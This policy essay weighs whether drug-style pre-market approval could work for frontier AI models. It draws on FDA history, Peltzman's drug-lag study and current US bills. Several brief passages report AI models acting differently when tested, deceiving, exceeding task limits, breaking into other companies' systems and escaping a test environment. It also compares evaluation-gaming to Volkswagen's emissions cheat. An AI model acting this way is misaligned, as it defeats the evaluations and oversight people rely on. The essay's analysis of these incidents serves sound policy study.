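A drug is the same molecule in every batch, so the FDA can pool results from thousands of patients and apply them to the next one. An AI model can change after release. A developer or customer can train it further on new data (fine-tuning) or connect it to software that lets it use tools and carry out long plans. Either change can make a harmless model dangerous, and the regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill requires a new review after "substantial modifications", a phrase regulators would have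 to turn into a workable rule.

The FDA has a partial solution for handling changes to medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can describe its planned changes in advance, and only changes outside the plan trigger a new review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) praises this mechanism, but notes that most of these devices do one narrow job that FDA reviewers can still assess. Listing the acceptable changes to a general-purpose model would be much harder, especially when people other than its developer can modify it.

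An AI model can also do harm before it is released, unlike a failed drug left on a shelf. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes treating AI like drugs, with free experimentation in the laboratory and a thorough check before release, but an unreleased model can be stolen, or can break into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did in July. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally wary of new regulation but finds it practical in principle to require laboratories to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model had met them.

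*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes an approval process for AI models, based mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft designs. A company planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computation would first need the regulator's permission. It would have to submit a timetable, forecasts of the model's capabilities and proof of its security measures. During training, the regulator would specify the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the company would receive a document stating how it could deploy the model and which precautions it had to continue.

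This scheme would give an AI regulator more power than the FDA has over early research. The FDA steps in before a company first gives a drug to people, but chemists don't need its permission to make new molecules. Even so, Salvador lists unauthorised deployment, for example inside an AI company, among the main difficulties.

### Measuring the danger

Drug reviewers know where to look for most kinds of harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and doctors have established ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it will occur. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, because none has happened. People can describe some possible catastrophes but can't estimate their probability, and there may be others no one has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the most important obstacle to an FDA for AI.

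One common method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It mostly finds problems testers thought to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently when someone tests it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes told testers that it suspected a test. The company warns in its draft prospectus that its models could "conceal or manipulate information", according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Companies list many remote risks in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence about any particular model. Tests can catch deception, though a regulator can't count the models that deceive successfully. OpenAI postponed a new model in September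 after its tests showed that the model tended to deceive and exceed the limits of its tasks, Sky News Arabia reports.

Car regulators have faced a similar problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official laboratory test and fully controlled emissions only during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. AI regulators could likewise monitor models in ordinary use, and researchers are developing ways to examine a model's internal workings instead of relying on its answers.

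Some dangers, such as cyberattacks, are easier to measure. The Just Security essay argued that testers can determine fairly objectively whether a model can exploit a real software flaw. They can also repeat the experiment thousands of times without endangering a patient. A successful attack in a test shows what a model can do, but the harm that follows also depends on who gets access and how quickly defenders repair their systems. A failed attack shows less, because the same model might succeed with better tools or instructions. Cyber tests can therefore justify refusing a model more easily than approving one.

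### Observing companies and enforcing a ban

Drug trials are hard to run in secret because the company needs the FDA's permission, hospitals, doctors and patients, and insurers generally won't pay for treatments outside the approved system. But an AI developer can train and test a model with its own staff. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where US government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in May 2022. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory AI audits, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. Outside evaluators working inside the labs could help, and Observer reports that Anthropic has begun to admit them.

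Even the FDA struggles to make companies complete tests once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the agency approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator that approved a model on the promise of later tests could expect the same difficulty.

A ban on unapproved frontier models would be easiest to enforce while training them takes huge data centres that few companies can afford. Officials could track the chips and electricity those centres use. But more efficient methods are making it cheaper to reach a given level of capability, and companies can train models in countries with weaker rules.

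The drug precedent is hardest to apply to open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. In 1937 officials recovered almost all of the Elixir Sulfanilamide that Massengill had made, but nobody can recall every copy of a downloaded model. A bill that Gottheimer introduced in October 2026 would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. Private users could still use these models.

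International agreement would matter more for AI than for drugs, because harm from a model can spread across borders. The history of drug regulation offers some encouragement. European countries once had looser rules than the United States, which might have drawn companies away, but they eventually moved towards the stricter American approach.

### Lessons instead of a template

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, brought together specialists to consider the FDA's example. It concluded that the agency is most useful "as a set of lessons" and not as a road map. Many participants opposed copying the FDA model exactly, and the group did not reach a consensus (AI Now Institute, 2024).

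One lesson from the FDA is that its approval process has, over time, taught doctors and researchers much more about how drugs work. The FDA and a company agree in advance on the outcomes a trial must measure, and the company has to document its reasoning. The AI Now Institute doubts that this method suits general-purpose models, because nobody can judge whether a product is safe and effective without knowing what it will be used for. It suggests that financial regulation, which considers risks across a whole system, may suit these models better.

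The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, is more favourable to the drug precedent. It recommends compulsory approval for general-purpose models, with a further check by existing regulators before anyone uses them in a high-risk field. It also warns that the FDA's methods may miss dangers outside a narrow medical use and that regulators may depend too heavily on industry expertise.

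The two institutes disagree partly because AI causes different kinds of harm. A regulator can judge whether a hiring tool discriminates only by looking at how employers use it, but a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous whatever its intended use. Approving the general-purpose model makes more sense for the second kind of harm, but it would require a well-funded regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute says Britain's civil aviation regulator has more than 1,000 staff and revenue of £140 million, many times CAISI's budget.

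### Fifty-six years and four months

Congress set labelling rules for drugs in 1906 and took another 56 years to require proof of efficacy. A common measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) both estimate that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 19% during a 30-day review, eightfold in a year, and about 23-fold in the 18 months between the SAFE AI Act's passage and the start of most of its requirements.

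Task length is only a rough guide to danger, and the trend may not last. The 56 years also include long periods of political deadlock. Once the elixir deaths created pressure to act, Congress enacted pre-market review in about eight months. But some of the delay was scientific, as Carpenter and Ezell stress that the FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials. A 1906 law requiring modern drug trials would have demanded methods scientists had not yet developed.

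One could infer that gradually turning voluntary tests into binding rules cannot work for AI, because developers would replace the models a test was designed for before it had a convincing record. Carpenter and Ezell generally favour learning through experiment, but concede that it has little to offer if the worst harm comes early.

The same numbers can also support the opposite conclusion, that if AI moves too fast for Congress, a voluntary scheme may be the only kind that can start in time. CAISI extended its testing to three more developers within weeks of the Mythos announcement, long before Congress could have passed a law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) adds that a statute would not end the delay, because ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. An agency can't simply act without a statute either, since courts expect Congress to authorise decisions of major economic and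 political importance.

Both inferences are partly right, because a voluntary scheme gets testing started quickly but is slow to produce a law. Congress could reduce this conflict by granting the legal power early, as it did for pipeline security, and letting an agency set the technical requirements later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a similar path for AI. Companies would first have to notify the government of large training runs, later submit a case that each run was safe, and eventually perhaps obtain approval. The requirements would still become stricter in stages, but a reckless developer could not opt out of the first one. The drawback is that Congress would give an agency broad power before anyone knew how well the agency would use it.

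### Waiting for a disaster

Like the elixir deaths, other disasters have led to new safety regimes. Mark and Scher's examples include the creation of the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. But Wildeford warned that a severe enough AI disaster might leave nobody to learn from it. The Common Dreams article points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which would be impossible if the harm were existential.

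How much weight this deserves depends on how likely such a disaster is, and there is no reliable estimate. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP, while Lorica considers the chance of catastrophe low. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world. Still, learning from disasters is acceptable only when the first one is likely to be limited. The harm from most fraud and many cyberattacks may be limited, but that is a poor assumption for a pathogen that spreads between people.

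Near misses can sometimes prompt regulation, as disasters do. Thalidomide was partly a near miss for the United States, where Salvador, citing the FDA, puts the number of affected births at 17. Congress still changed the law, but thousands of injured children in other countries had shown what Americans had escaped. An AI catastrophe could reach every country at once, in which case no country could learn from harm elsewhere first.

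Aviation shows how the lesson of a near miss can fail to reach the people who need it. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the government opened a confidential system through which any pilot could report such events.

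The AI incidents of summer 2026 were near misses in this sense. They helped prompt several bills, although Baker Botts noted in November that none of the incidents laboratories disclosed had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The incidents' influence may fade, and people disagree about what nearly happened. A developer can call an escape from a test environment a configuration error, while its critics call it a loss of control. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends requiring companies to disclose near misses, which would at least let outsiders judge them.

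### What drug approval has cost

Many opponents of an FDA for AI object to approval regulation itself, regardless of how a country adopts it. Much of their evidence builds on *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973), a study of the 1962 drug amendments. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient each year. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1, or 61% lower.

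To find out whether the law was responsible, Peltzman built a statistical model from data on prescription sales and spending on doctors in the years before the amendments. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the amendments, so he attributed the whole fall to them. He then estimated that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, with a net cost equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

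The model uses only 15 years of data. It would also count any other change after 1962 as an effect of the law, including greater caution among companies after thalidomide or a shortage of promising chemicals. The article leaves out the amendments' effects on drug safety, which Peltzman discussed in a separate study. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on his article in the same journal. A sympathetic profile, Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), describes hostile questioning at a hearing but says the FDA later began to concede that a "drug lag" existed.

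Peltzman's comparison with Britain is harder to dismiss. US companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British companies in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Britain was running its voluntary review during the later period, so this roughly compares voluntary safety review in Britain with compulsory proof of efficacy in the US. It suggests that the voluntary system held back fewer drugs, though the counts don't measure how many of those drugs were worth having.

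These findings transfer only partly to AI. The 1938 law already required safety applications when companies were introducing 41.5 new drugs a year, so Peltzman measured the effect of adding proof of efficacy and removing the FDA's deadline. The main AI proposals concern safety, and Gottheimer and Lawler's bill includes a deadline.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter essay, argues that delays in approving drugs cause deaths that nobody counts. Its main example is the heart drug propranolol, which the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. Officials are blamed for approving a harmful drug but rarely for delaying a good one, so they tend to be too cautious. The essay adds that delaying a general-purpose model would hold back medicine, cybersecurity and many other fields at once.

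Supporters can answer that the proposed AI reviews last weeks, while a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision, and tests on a model are usually much quicker than trials on patients. *Peltzman Revisited* also finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. That result supports the critics' view that delay is harmful, but it also shows that an agency can shorten the delay without giving up its veto.

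### Large firms, politics and free speech

Companies that already have lawyers and compliance staff can more easily afford approval. Alan Al-Qareh, an AI analyst interviewed by Sky News Arabia, thinks requirements costing a billion dollars would be fatal to start-ups. He would instead make companies insure against the harm they cause. Supporters of approval usually respond by proposing exemptions for small developers, and Salvador notes that the most capable models already cost more than $100 million to train in 2024. But an exemption based on size or computing power could cover a dangerous model from a small company that had found a cheaper method.

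Politicians can also misuse the power to refuse products. In 2011 the US health secretary overruled the FDA's decision to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge later found that she had acted for political reasons and without scientific justification. A government could similarly hold up an AI model because it disliked the developer or the model's answers.

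Anthropic's draft bill would limit this danger. According to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. This protection would also make the response to a real threat slower and narrower. However, officials can already interfere with releases through export controls, so rejecting an approval law would not keep politics out of release decisions.

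The constitutional objection is that requiring a licence to release a model is a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. Mark and Scher, who work for organisations concerned about AI risk, think courts would probably protect what people produce with AI models but not the models' weights. Even if courts treated a model's release as speech, they expect that approval regulation could survive if the law set clear standards, required prompt decisions, allowed court appeals and made the government justify each refusal. These safeguards might be unnecessary if the tests ignored the content of a model's output, but a test for dangerous biological advice could hardly ignore it.

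The requirement that the government justify a refusal is hard to reconcile with the drug precedent, in which the regulator can refuse approval simply because the company's evidence is inadequate. If courts applied the full set of free-speech safeguards to AI, a regulator might have to show that a model was dangerous before blocking it, and testing methods may not yet be good enough to show this.
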